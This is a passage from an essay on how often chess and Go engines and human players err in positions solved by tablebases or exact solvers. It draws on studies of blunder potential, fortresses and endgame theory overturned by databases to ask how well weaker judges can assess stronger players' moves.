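*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and a later version of Leela, testing both mainly without search on endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish was wrong in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings, and Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece ones. In four of the harder test sets, the researchers also let the programs search 400 positions. Both improved greatly, and the gap between them narrowed.

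These figures are weak evidence about Stockfish at full strength. Its evaluation network is small and fast because the engine relies on searching a very large number of positions. The researchers also set both programs to 2850, the highest rating Stockfish's adjustable setting offered. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the unrestricted version at about 3600 in longer games, though on its own scale.

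Some of the mistakes were unlike those of a strong human. In one group of endings, Black had only a king and a pawn. Sadmine and colleagues remark that human players would usually not miss a chance to capture the pawn. When White had a queen and rook, it was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong and 57.5% of those it got right. Capturing may not be the best move in every such position, but a modest judge could probably notice errors of this kind.

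All these versions are now old. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 rating points from version 17 to version 18, and version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. No one seems to have published an exhaustive tablebase test of either. The closest substitute is a set of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish without tablebases and Stockfish with tablebases for up to six pieces. A contributor to the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* quoted the results in February 2026 without naming the engine's version. The side without tablebases scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 rating points with a margin of error of 1.46.

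That result suggests that the engine rarely loses to an equal because of mistakes in small endings. It does not show that such mistakes are rare, because the opponent may fail to exploit them and many games are effectively decided before the board is down to six pieces.

Repeating the exhaustive test today would be more complicated because, according to the same thread, some networks "were trained with tablebase data included". Testing such a network on the same endings would partly measure how much of the tablebase it had learned in training, even if it had no tablebase to consult during play.

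### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgames that decomposition search can solve. Most of the 22 original problems have only one or two winning moves. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the 22 problems without search and in 74% with a search of 100 positions. On the 126 positions from the solver's own games, which tend to get easier as play goes on, it found one in 94% without search and 98% with the same search.

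The researchers then had KataGo and the solver play each other from 120 positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver won all 120 games as White, while KataGo won 109 as White and lost 11. KataGo searched 100 positions per move according to the talk by Haque and colleagues, but 500 according to the published paper.

Losing 9% of won games is consistent with a much lower error rate per move, because a single slip is enough to lose. If a program is right 98.3% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get six difficult decisions in a row right with probability

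$$0.983^6 \approx 0.90$$

Longer searches did not reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the length of the search ten times, up to 102,400 positions. The weak network improved steadily on most of the test sets, though it still solved only about 60% of the hardest problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

In one of the original problems, the only winning move is K1. KataGo's policy gives it 10%, while three losing moves get 35%, 17% and 11%. As the researchers extended the search to 200,000 positions, KataGo switched between the three losing moves and never chose K1. Its estimate of White's chance of winning stayed around 30–34%, although White can force a win. A judge who relied on this estimate would conclude that White was probably losing and had little to gain from finding a better move.

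KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow strips of open territory whose values differ only slightly. The network had not learned which corridor was worth more, and it often chose a simple capture instead. Such mistakes lose the game in these problems, but a player who is ten points ahead in an ordinary game can make many of them and still win, so KataGo's training, which rewards winning, may do little to remove them.

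### Testing against some opponents or against all

A tablebase value accounts for every possible reply, while a score from actual games depends on which opponents the tester chose. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* reports a recent experiment that shows how much this choice can affect the score. Language models wrote every weight of small game-playing networks from the rules, without training. The networks are weak, but two of the endings they play, king and rook against king, and king and queen against king, are small enough to test completely.

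Claude Opus 5 wrote one pair of these networks. Against a single optimal defender, its rook network achieved mate 61.79% of the time and its queen network 54.41%. A check of every possible defence showed that the rook network could force mate from only 8.66% of positions and the queen network from 29.16%. Testing against a single defender had greatly overstated the reliability of both networks and made the rook network look like the better one.

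An optimal defender is not the hardest test, because it plays the moves that would hold out longest against a perfect attacker. A different move might lose faster against perfect play but lead to a position where this particular network makes a mistake.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the paper's main pair of networks, which faced a different opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. The rook network finds an immediate mate in 84.9% of the positions that allow one, but it won only 0.57% of 3,000 full games. The queen network never misses an immediate mate and won 9.13% of its full games. A third rook network, written by Grok 4.7, gave mate in 41.5% of 200 games against a king that moved at random and in 1% against an optimal defender.

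Superhuman programs can also have exploitable weaknesses. Husna and Müller cite work by Tony Wang and colleagues, who trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when KataGo used some search. KataGo's record against professionals and other programs hadn't revealed the weakness because none of those opponents had been looking for it.

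### Fortresses

Beginners can correctly judge some positions that a top engine gets wrong. One example is a fortress, in which one side has far less material but still holds a draw because the stronger side cannot break through. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress in which White has extra rooks that can't achieve anything. If White offers them, Black can decline and keep moving the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluated the position as clearly winning for White, and scored it as a draw only when the fifty-move rule came within reach of its search. According to the essay, Leela did no better.

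This is almost the reverse of the king move to e6, which no person can check. Here a person needs only one general observation, that White cannot make progress, while the engine searches a great many variations and finds White well ahead in material at the end of each.

The essay argues that Stockfish would still beat any human despite such gaps, just as an AI system could overpower people while failing at some tasks they find easy. This limited argument is sound, and it also means that a judge who catches an engine in an obvious error learns very little about its next move, which is still far more likely to be right than the judge's own choice.

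A commenter on the essay attributes the weakness's persistence to how Stockfish is developed. Its developers test proposed changes in games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them had not gained enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better", according to its release notes, thanks to general improvements in its search. But a process that selects for winning games does little to correct errors that seldom cause a loss, even when those errors would badly mislead someone using the engine to find out whether a position is won.

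## How often people are wrong, and on which positions

A tablebase can grade a person's moves as easily as an engine's. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) used one to grade about 227 million moves by 237,000 experienced players on Lichess. Each position had at most six pieces, and the player had at least one move that kept a win and at least one that threw it away. The players made a mistake about 6% of the time. Leela, with a small search, made one mistake in 29,000 positions in the four-piece endings. The two sets of positions differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

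The players still won 31% of games after a move that gave up a winning position, and won only 74% after a move that preserved one.

The error rate varies enormously from one position to another, so the 6% average is not much help in designing a test for judges. To explain this variation, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compares the effects of the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position.

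### Why they used exact values

Anderson and colleagues started with about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between top players. They took the positions with at most six pieces and dropped those in which no legal move was a mistake. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They checked each decision against a tablebase.

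They could have kept the earlier parts of the games by using an engine to grade the moves, but the error count would then have partly reflected the engine's idiosyncrasies. An engine may rate one of two moves higher even though both lead to the same result, with perfect play and in practice. It is hard to call the lower-rated move an error, and there is no obvious point at which a drop in evaluation becomes a mistake.

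*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares each human move with the engine's choice, while acknowledging that the engine's move is not necessarily the best one. It also measures a position's difficulty by the time the engine needs to search 21 moves ahead, which was 3.87 seconds in one example. Search time is a questionable guide to what people find hard, because a beginner can understand a fortress that an engine misjudges after a long search.

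### Blunder potential

Anderson and colleagues used a much simpler measure of difficulty. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are mistakes, its blunder potential is

$$\beta = \frac{b}{n}$$

This is the chance that a player who moved at random would make a mistake. Real players do much better than that, and a simple model roughly reproduces their error rates. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given mistake. The n − b correct moves then have a total weight of c(n − b) and the mistakes a total weight of b, so the chance of a mistake is

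$$\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.8, the model gives 0.8/(15 − 14 × 0.8), or about 21%, for amateurs and 0.8/(100 − 99 × 0.8), or about 4%, for top players. The risk rises steeply as correct moves become scarce:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
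| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 56% | 16% |

The last row describes a position with twenty legal moves, only one of which is correct. Players generally made more mistakes as b rose, and among positions with a single correct move, they made more as n rose, even though the only good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

The model describes averages and is of little use for predicting errors in a particular position. It gives the same error rate for an obvious recapture as for the king move to e6 if each is the only correct move among the same number of moves. It also counts a move that turns a win into a loss the same as one that turns a win into a draw.

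### Skill matters less than the position

Stronger players made fewer mistakes, by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential. But the position affected the error rate more than the player's rating did. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, the weakest made mistakes less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did when it was 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 made mistakes more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

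A 600-point rating lead makes little difference on a single move but gives an expected score of about 0.97 per game, partly because small differences add up over a game. If one player errs on 5% of moves and another on 7.5%, and mistakes are independent from move to move, the first has about a 21% chance of making thirty moves without a mistake and the second about 10%.

The researchers also tried to predict individual mistakes. They took 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them mistakes, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results were:

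- Blunder potential alone predicted 73% correctly.
- The ratings of both players predicted 55%.
- The time left on the player's clock predicted 53%.
- All the measures of difficulty together predicted 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve this.

The fuller measures of difficulty included the opponent's chances of going wrong on the next move. If a losing move leaves the opponent with many ways to err, the player may find it harder to see that the move loses. As expected, players made more mistakes when the opponent's chance of error was higher in positions with only one correct move, but they made fewer in positions with only one possible mistake, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

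Skill was more informative among players facing the exact same position. For 25 positions, each with more than 500 amateur mistakes, the player's rating predicted 62% of decisions correctly in an evenly balanced sample.

A weak judge with easy positions could outscore a strong judge with hard ones, so anyone testing judges should report the difficulty of the positions as carefully as the judges' ratings. Outside a test, a supervisor can't use blunder potential to decide which moves need a closer look, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answers.

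### Time

Most of the amateur games were very fast. To study the effect of time, the researchers used games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. The error rate hardly depended on the time remaining until about ten seconds were left, then rose sharply. In a longer version of the study under the same title, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) add that error rates with ten seconds left ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on the player's rating, but converged on about 11% for players of all ratings as the clock approached zero.

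Difficulty also mattered more than time. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left made fewer mistakes in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left made in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8.

Players made mistakes more often when they took longer to move. They erred on 4% of the moves they played almost instantly and on more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. They could probably tell when they were unsure and slowed down, but the extra time did not fully make up for the difficulty. If judges behave the same way, a supervisor could treat a slow verdict as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

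These results come from snap decisions, so an experimenter who gives each judge ten minutes should not expect the same error rates. Ten minutes could still be better than ten seconds despite the flat part of the curve, because players with a minute on the clock have to save most of it for later moves.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

Some six-piece positions occurred thousands of times on the server, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the error rate against rating for individual positions. In some of these positions, stronger players made fewer mistakes. In several others, rating made almost no difference, and in several more, the error rate rose with rating. They call the last group skill-anomalous.

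In each skill-anomalous example, the player to move had a forced win and no way to lose. The stronger players had nothing to gain by giving up the win, so their errors were not calculated risks. The 2017 version repeats the analysis for players who had at least ten seconds left and had thought for longer than the median of 0.735 seconds. The same positions remained anomalous, so speed alone does not explain the errors either.

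The researchers suggest a comparison with how children learn English verbs. A child may say "spoke" at first, change to "speaked" after learning the past-tense rule, and return to "spoke" after learning the exceptions. Chess players may likewise learn a general principle and apply it to a position where it fails. If so, the strongest players should get these positions right again, but too few of them reached the positions to test this.

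Whatever causes this effect, it complicates choosing judges by rating. A higher-rated judge is the better choice on average but may be the worse choice for particular positions, and the average does not show which positions those are.

The moves that led to a position also affected how well people played it, even though the best move almost never depends on them. In frequently occurring positions, the error rates after the two most common preceding moves differed by at least five percentage points in more than 10% of cases and by at least twenty in more than 1%. The earlier moves may draw a player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or the player may already have had a poor plan. Judges who see only a diagram don't see the earlier moves, so their scores may differ from those of people who follow the whole game.

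### When an engine's "equal" is not equal for people

Most positions in a game have too many pieces for a tablebase, and there a person has only the engine's estimate. As a forecast of human results, it is good on average. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that if v is the engine's evaluation for the side to move, the average score of human players from such positions follows

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-av}}$$

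almost perfectly, where a adjusts for the engine's scale. An evaluation of zero corresponds to a score of 50%. The curve flattens only a little for weaker players, although it shifts when one player is much stronger than the other.

An average over many positions can hide differences between them. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, used 26.4 million Lichess games from October 2025 to examine 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as level to within a tenth of a pawn. Park estimated White's expected score in each game from the players' ratings and the speed of the game, then averaged the difference between the actual and expected scores for each position. If the positions were equally easy for both sides, these averages would be random noise.

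To test whether the same positions favour White among different players, Park divided the players' accounts at random into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group. Positions that favoured White in one group tended to favour White in the other, even in comparison with other positions from the same opening. On average, a tilt of five percentage points in one group corresponded to about 3.5 points in the other, a slope of 0.69. Correcting for measurement noise brought the slope close to one. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the positions within their openings produced a slope as large as 0.69.

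Park repeated the measurement on 25.0 million games from June 2026, and the October tilts predicted the June ones with a slope of 0.90. The pattern also held in games between accounts absent from the October analysis. Leela and Stockfish both rated all but one of the positions close to level, and the small advantages Stockfish still gave one side explained only about 2% of the variation within openings.

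Most tilts are small, typically about two percentage points. In 71 positions, the tilt was at least five percentage points in the same direction in both groups. A five-point tilt is about the effect of a fifty-point rating difference. Some of these positions come from sharp gambits, but others are quiet, with no obvious tactics. In the 71 positions, players on the side that tends to do worse also took longer over their next move, averaging 4.2 seconds against 2.5 seconds for players on the other side.

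An engine's verdict of "equal" can be correct and still mislead a human player, because it is based on both sides finding good moves. Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play and each side has three moves to make. White faces a blunder potential of 0.8 on each move, and Black faces 0.2. With c = 15, and treating the moves as independent, White has a 51% chance of making at least one mistake and Black has a 5% chance. With c = 100, the chances are 11% and less than 1%. An amateur would therefore be better off playing Black, even though the position is a draw.

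Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, found that the engine put about 64% of positions in 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship within one pawn of equality. According to Park, Barthelemy also found that the lines experts have most trouble finding are concentrated near equality. A close evaluation is therefore a poor guide to how hard the position will be to play.

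Park's results do not establish that the positions themselves cause the tilt. People choose their openings, and those who enter a particular line may have studied it. The favoured side moved faster than players did in comparable neutral positions, which is some evidence that they were playing from memory. Park plans to settle the question with a randomised experiment that assigns players to both sides. The games were also fast (76% of the data came from blitz), and nobody has proved that these openings are drawn.

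A tablebase would remove the last of these doubts, because a researcher could look for the same kind of tilt in endings that are proven draws. But players reach any one of those exact positions far less often than they reach a popular opening.

### Choosing a move and judging one

All the error rates so far come from people choosing their own moves, whereas a judge has to assess a move that someone else has chosen. Judging is easier when the move is difficult to find but simple to check, as in the Saavedra position. It can be harder because players can avoid moves they do not understand. For example, a player who sees a checkmate in one can play it without working out whether a quiet king move also wins, but a judge who is shown the king move has to work that out.

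Salant and Spenkuch found strong signs that players avoid such moves. They compared two accounts of how people choose. In one, the player evaluates a set of moves and picks the one that looks best. In the other, called satisficing, the player examines moves one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough.

The two accounts predict opposite effects when one of several winning moves becomes harder to evaluate. A player looking for the best move will sometimes overrate the difficult one and choose it, so the other winning moves should become less popular. A satisficing player will more often fail to see that the difficult move is good enough and go on to another, so the others should become more popular. Salant and Spenkuch, who measured difficulty mainly by the distance to mate, found the second pattern. They could statistically reject the first account for more than 80% of the 61,337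 players with enough recorded decisions. A player can therefore make few errors while being unable to evaluate many of the moves on the board.

They also tested judgement directly, in what seems to be the closest thing to a large trial of human judges on solved positions. In April 2023 they recruited 3,966 online chess players and showed each up to 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted. The players had 5 to 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. They knew the three types were equally likely, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a prize draw.

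People got 37% of the answers wrong, compared with 67% expected from guessing. The reported averages imply an error rate of about 49% for drawing moves and 31% for winning and losing moves. Draws may be harder to recognise because that requires ruling out a win for either side.

Ten extra moves to mate also added about six percentage points to the error rate, and nearly eleven when Salant and Spenkuch compared moves of the same piece in the same position.

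The figures of 6% for choosing and 37% for judging aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that people are six times worse at judging. In the games, 69% of the available moves were winning, and a player needed to find only one. The experiment included equal numbers of all three types of move, spread the winning and losing moves evenly over distances to mate of up to fifty moves, and asked for a three-way answer. A fair comparison would have the same people choose and judge in the same positions.

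The task in the experiment also differed slightly from judging advice. A judge who correctly sees that a move leads to a draw must also know whether the player could have won instead to decide if the move was a mistake.

Anderson and colleagues tested another form of judgement in an online quiz. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had made a mistake. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time. The prediction program scored 79%, but it relied almost entirely on blunder potential, which is calculated from the tablebase. The participants had to recognise the more dangerous position without the tablebase, and they did so fairly well. That skill is useful for deciding where to look, but the quiz did not show them White's move and ask whether it was sound.

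Skill may matter more for evaluating whole positions than the results on individual moves suggest. *Intuition in chess* had 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluate positions after a brief look. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors, and players again evaluated complex positions less accurately than simple ones. The 44% isn't comparable with the 55% accuracy of ratings in predicting single mistakes, because the two studies measured different things. Still, the result suggests that choosing stronger judges is worthwhile, at least for assessing whole positions.

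## What exhaustive solutions overturned and whether experts could learn from them

For more than a century, chess players believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops if it reached a position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. The defending king and knight stand together near a corner, and the bishops seem unable to dislodge them. In 1981 the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman still thought it "probably a draw". Two years later Ken Thompson computed the whole ending and found that the bishops generally win, as Müller and Haworth recount in *Rook versus Bishop* (2013).

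Kling and Horwitz were right that the defence is hard to break, but it is only temporary. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on how an engine should handle this ending, gives 45 moves for the win from the Kling and Horwitz position and 66 for the longest win in the ending. Every long win passes through a position of this type. White needs several moves to force Black out of the corner, and must then play precisely to stop Black from setting up the same defence in another corner.

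In this case the experts had the result wrong. In other endings they had the result right but did not know how to achieve it, and occasionally they learned how after further study. These differences matter when choosing a judge for a stronger player's moves. A judge who thinks a won position is drawn will see no harm in a move that gives the win away. A judge who knows the position is won but not how to win it will watch for such a move but may not recognise it. A judge who has learned the method has some chance of catching it.

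### Results that experts had wrong

Experts have also been too optimistic about winning. They assumed that a queen with pawns on the g- and h-files would beat a lone queen. John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician who wrote several books based on the databases, pointed out in 2005 that the game is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed.

A more recent reversal concerns a position from a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky. White has a rook and two pawns against a bishop and two pawns. Endgame theorists considered this a fortress, and Karsten Müller, a German grandmaster and endgame author, had repeated the claim many times. White's known winning plan was to bring the king to c6, and Black seemed able to keep it out. Jonathan Hawkins showed in a 2012 book that White can win, and one way is to exchange a pair of pawns at the right moment. The exchange looks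 wrong because the side trying to win usually wants to keep its pawns. After the exchange, White needs another 50 moves to reach a winning capture or promotion, or 73 to mate. Müller and Haworth report that the engines of 2013 could not find this win without the tables.

Tiviakov won the game by getting the king to c6. A defender can lose a drawn position by making mistakes, so the win did not disprove the fortress.

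Composers of endgame studies, artificial positions with a single intended solution, have had the same problem. John Roycroft published one in 1960 in which White promotes a pawn to a knight and appears to draw. Chess for All Ages' *Tablebase 1* (2009) checked the final position and found that Black wins it in 94 moves. The two other knight moves that Roycroft's book gave as draws also lose, in 50 and 58 moves.

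Sometimes the old verdict turns out to be right. In *The Behting study is sound*, Nunn returned to a 1908 study for which he had proposed a second way to draw. His alternative led to a position where he could not easily see how Black would break through. Marc Bourzutschky, who later computed the eight-piece tables for Lichess, helped to settle the question, and the composer's solution stood.

These cases are known because they surprised people, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. Müller and Haworth describe endgame theory as fairly stable and say the verdict on a major position very rarely changes.

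### Wins longer than the rules allow

The longest wins Thompson found with two bishops take 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate, so under the fifty-move rule the defender could claim a draw first. FIDE, the international chess federation, had already allowed more moves in a few endings, and in the late 1980s it set a limit of 75 for a short list that included two bishops against a knight. But databases kept revealing longer wins in other endings, and in 1992 FIDE returned to fifty moves for all endings. Whether the two bishops win therefore depends on the rules in force, although the 45-move win from the Kling and Horwitz position fits within the fifty-move limit if the count has just restarted.

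The longest known wins soon exceeded any limit a tournament could use. ChessBase (2022) gives most of the records below. Conversion means a capture or promotion that keeps the win, or mate if that comes first.

| Pieces | Longest win to conversion | Longest win to mate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 moves | 35 moves |
| 5 | – | 115 moves |
| 6 | 243 moves | 262 moves |
| 7 | 517 moves | 549 moves |
| 8, without pawns | 584 moves | – |

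The 262-move win begins with the king move to e6. In 2006, Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced the 517-move win, which occurs in the ending of queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. The 549-move mate came from the first complete seven-piece tables in 2012. It starts with a pawn in place of White's knight, and White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, reaching the same ending as the 517-move win. Bourzutschky prefers to count to conversion because preliminary moves like these can inflate a count to mate. The 584 moves are almost certainly a count to conversion too.

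Up to seven pieces, the record for the longest win had roughly doubled with each extra piece, and some people expected a win of about 1,000 moves with eight. Rocky64, in *Eight-piece tablebases*, describes the search in 2021, when the longest win found took 400 moves to conversion. Bourzutschky had generated only about 15% of the pawnless endings but was "quite confident to have captured the longest ones". The current record is 184 moves longer, so even the person computing the answers had misjudged them. His broader suspicion that a crowded board would offer more captures that cut the game short still looks right, since the record grew by only 13% from seven pieces to eight.

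Bourzutschky thinks endings with nine pieces could play out differently from those with eight, because the difference in strength between the two sides is always odd with nine pieces and always even with eight. On the usual scale a queen counts nine, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, all odd numbers. The kings aren't counted, which leaves seven pieces in a nine-piece ending and six in an eight-piece ending.

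Some of the eight-piece discoveries are easy to follow. In one position with equal material, whichever side has to move loses. Rocky64 notes that a person can understand the play and Stockfish can solve it. The solution of the 400-move win, by contrast, "defies human understanding and engine analysis".

### Real games judged again

Record positions seldom resemble positions from real games. The eight-piece tables that Lichess released in 2026 also cover endings that strong players reached and other strong players then analysed for years.

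The most famous example is from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had a bishop and one pawn against a knight and three pawns. At move 66 he moved his bishop from g2 to b7 and lost. The only move that draws is bishop to h1 (66...Bh1). Both squares are on the same long diagonal, but h1 is the corner at its end, where a bishop usually has little to do.

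According to Lichess, analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that this was the only drawing move. FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero wrote in 2012, was the first program able to resolve the position. It solves one position at a time and works only when each side has a single piece besides its king and pawns. The new tables confirm the conclusion, which people had already reached, but only with decades of work and a special program.

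The tables also show a missed win in the 1976 draw between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi. Korchnoi reached an ending with the same material against Ruslan Ponomariov in 2001, this time as White. That position was also a win, and he won it, but only after several errors by both sides.

A game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky in 2000 shows how a rule of thumb can mislead. Players expect a draw in that type of ending when the defender's bishop can control the corner behind the defender's own rook's pawn. Black had such a bishop, but White could still have won.

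Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have solved some nine-piece endings, including one between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian at the 2012 Tata Steel tournament, in which White was winning. Carlsen and Aronian were then the two highest-rated players in the world, and Lichess reports that both of them and a commentator missed a couple of things. In another nine-piece ending, from 2023, Michael Adams had a winning position against Hannes Stefánsson but drew.

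Top players sometimes play such endings well. Kasparov won the sixteenth game of the 1990 championship match by playing an eight-piece position quite accurately. Lichess chose its games to illustrate the tables, so the errors in them are weak evidence of how common errors are.

Engines can find the right move in these endings while misjudging the result. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position where Black's only winning move is rook to a2. A strong engine with six-piece tables chose it after a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black only slightly better. Someone relying on the engine would play the correct move but might still conclude there was no win to look for.

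In 2011, Boris Gelfand and Vassily Ivanchuk reached an ending that was correctly believed to be drawn, but the accepted way of defending it was wrong. Ivanchuk had a bishop and two pawns against a rook and two pawns. Engines with six-piece tables found no win for White, and FinalGen later proved the draw. The usual defence is to keep the bishop on the long diagonal and wait, but at move 70 Ivanchuk had to leave the diagonal at once, and he did. Every other move loses, yet a judge who knew only that the ending was a drawn fortress might have rejected his move as a needless risk.

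### Why perfect moves can look senseless

People usually win an ending by following a plan with recognisable steps, such as bringing the king forward, tying the enemy pieces to a weak pawn and then attacking it. A program with a database instead picks the winning move with the shortest remaining distance. The computation that produced those distances used no intermediate goals, so the moves may not follow a plan that people could discover.

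The win in the Tiviakov ending shows how strange a solution can look. After the pawn exchange, one line of best play takes White's king from d5 to c4, the next square diagonally, by way of d6, e6, f5, e4 and d3. The detour helps the king and rook take squares away from the bishop. Müller and Haworth describe this general purpose as a fight to dominate the bishop, but knowing it would not help a player predict the king's route.

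Perfect defence can look just as odd. In one line of a related ending, with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, Black's best defence is to move the bishop to e5, although the natural choice is to keep it guarding the pawn. Without this move, Black loses 15 moves sooner. The move can be explained, because the bishop controls more important squares from e5.

Some of the strangeness comes from how the database measures distance. Müller and Haworth give two lines from the same ending, one chosen by distance to conversion alone and the other by distance to mate as well. Both are perfect by distance to conversion, but they diverge at move 74. In many positions several moves are equally fast, and the program may pick any of them. A person who sees a puzzling move therefore can't tell whether it is essential, one of several equally fast moves, or a move that keeps the win without making progress.

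Miller and colleagues cite Nunn's study of the databases as evidence that optimal play can look "foreign and outright weird". But Nunn was largely trying to find the parts that people could use. In the ending of queen against rook, known as a win since the eighteenth century, he divided the win into stages according to how far the attacker had pushed the defender back. Some of his recommended lines are slower than the database's, because a slightly longer win with a clear pattern is easier to learn.

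The hardest stage is the third-rank defence, in which the rook stays on the defender's third rank and cuts off the attacking king. In one key position the queen appears to dominate the board, but the winning move withdraws it to f4. A little study shows that the rook no longer has a safe square on the third rank, so Black must move the king. In the main line, the queen then breaks the defence with a check on the other side of the board.

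Nunn thought a strong player could work out how to win at the next stage during a game, but would have to know the method in advance to get past this one. Once someone points out the reason for the queen's retreat, checking it takes only a few moves. In this respect the retreat is more like the Saavedra promotion than the king move to e6.

### Browne against Belle

Queen against rook was also the ending in which a grandmaster first played a serious contest against a database. Edward Freeborough had edited a 130-page book about it in 1895, so players had plenty of analysis. In 1978 Walter Browne, the United States champion, played the side with the queen against Belle, a chess machine built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories. Belle defended using the complete table for the ending. From the starting position, perfect play would have won the rook or given mate in 31 moves.

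After 45 moves, Browne saw that he could not win by move 50 and conceded a draw. He studied the ending and played Belle again later that month from a different position, this time capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one the rule allowed. DavidMMIX points out in *Browne v Belle* that Browne used the same device repeatedly in the last 16 moves of the win, creating positions in which Black would be safe if allowed to pass but any move makes things worse.

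This is good evidence that a grandmaster can learn something from a perfect opponent. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* attributes the second result to better preparation, which is plausible. But Browne played only two games, and they began from different positions. He had learned enough to win one difficult position, but his play was still imperfect, and one more wasted move would have turned the win into another draw.

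Belle defended optimally, but it was not the hardest possible opponent for a person. In a later experiment on the same ending, a program that accounted for common human habits caused larger errors, on average, than a standard database program did.

Later grandmasters had books based on the databases, but some still failed to win the ending. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich had a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook and was close to winning the rook. But he made a careless king move at move 111, which allowed Jakovenko to force a draw by stalemate.

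### Study without a database, and study with one

An earlier game shows how much experts can achieve with ordinary analysis. At the 1979 Rio Interzonal, Jan Timman had a rook and pawn against Dragoljub Velimirović's bishop and pawn. The French analyst André Chéron had published a long study of this ending in 1948. During the game's overnight breaks, which were normal at the time, Timman and his assistant Ulf Andersson worked through Chéron's analysis and improved on it.

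The position was a draw until Velimirović made a mistake with his king at move 68. With best play, White then needed 36 moves to reach conversion. Velimirović resigned after Timman's move 103. Over those 35 moves each player gave away at most nine moves in total, and their errors nearly cancelled out, so the win took about as long as it would have between perfect players. The game took place eight years before anyone published a database for the ending.

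Timman and Andersson had learned a method, although the literature generally overrated White's chances. Chéron's work implied that White should always win, and the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky later agreed. With the white pawn on a2 and the black pawn on a3, as in the game, White wins 81% of positions with White to move but only 39% with Black to move. In his analysis, Timman correctly identified the areas where Black's king is safe.

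Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to know whether an expert could learn an ending from a database. His subject was John Roycroft, whose 1960 study the tables later refuted. Roycroft studied the ending of two bishops against a knight with the help of Thompson's results and tried to win test positions against perfect defence. He made progress but did not master the ending. His account appeared in 1988 as "Expert against oracle".

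Roycroft's difficulties suggest that unrestricted access to correct answers is a weak form of teaching. They do not show that nobody could learn the ending, since he was one person, and an authority on composed studies rather than a grandmaster. A database can confirm that a move wins and give the best reply to it, but the student has to work out which features of the position mattered. This was easier for Browne, whose ending had one fewer piece and much shorter wins.

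### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to make the teaching more selective. They looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that it used and people did not, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

At each layer, AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. To find one, they looked for a direction that separated positions in the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred from positions in an inferior line, and that used as few of the numbers as possible.

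They first tested the method on ideas that already have names, using themes from a standard set of chess puzzles. When they pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction for a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the directions affect the network's choices, at least for familiar ideas.

To be kept, a new idea had to contain something that a mathematical comparison found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable to another AI system, which studied positions illustrating the idea and was then tested on choosing moves in new positions.

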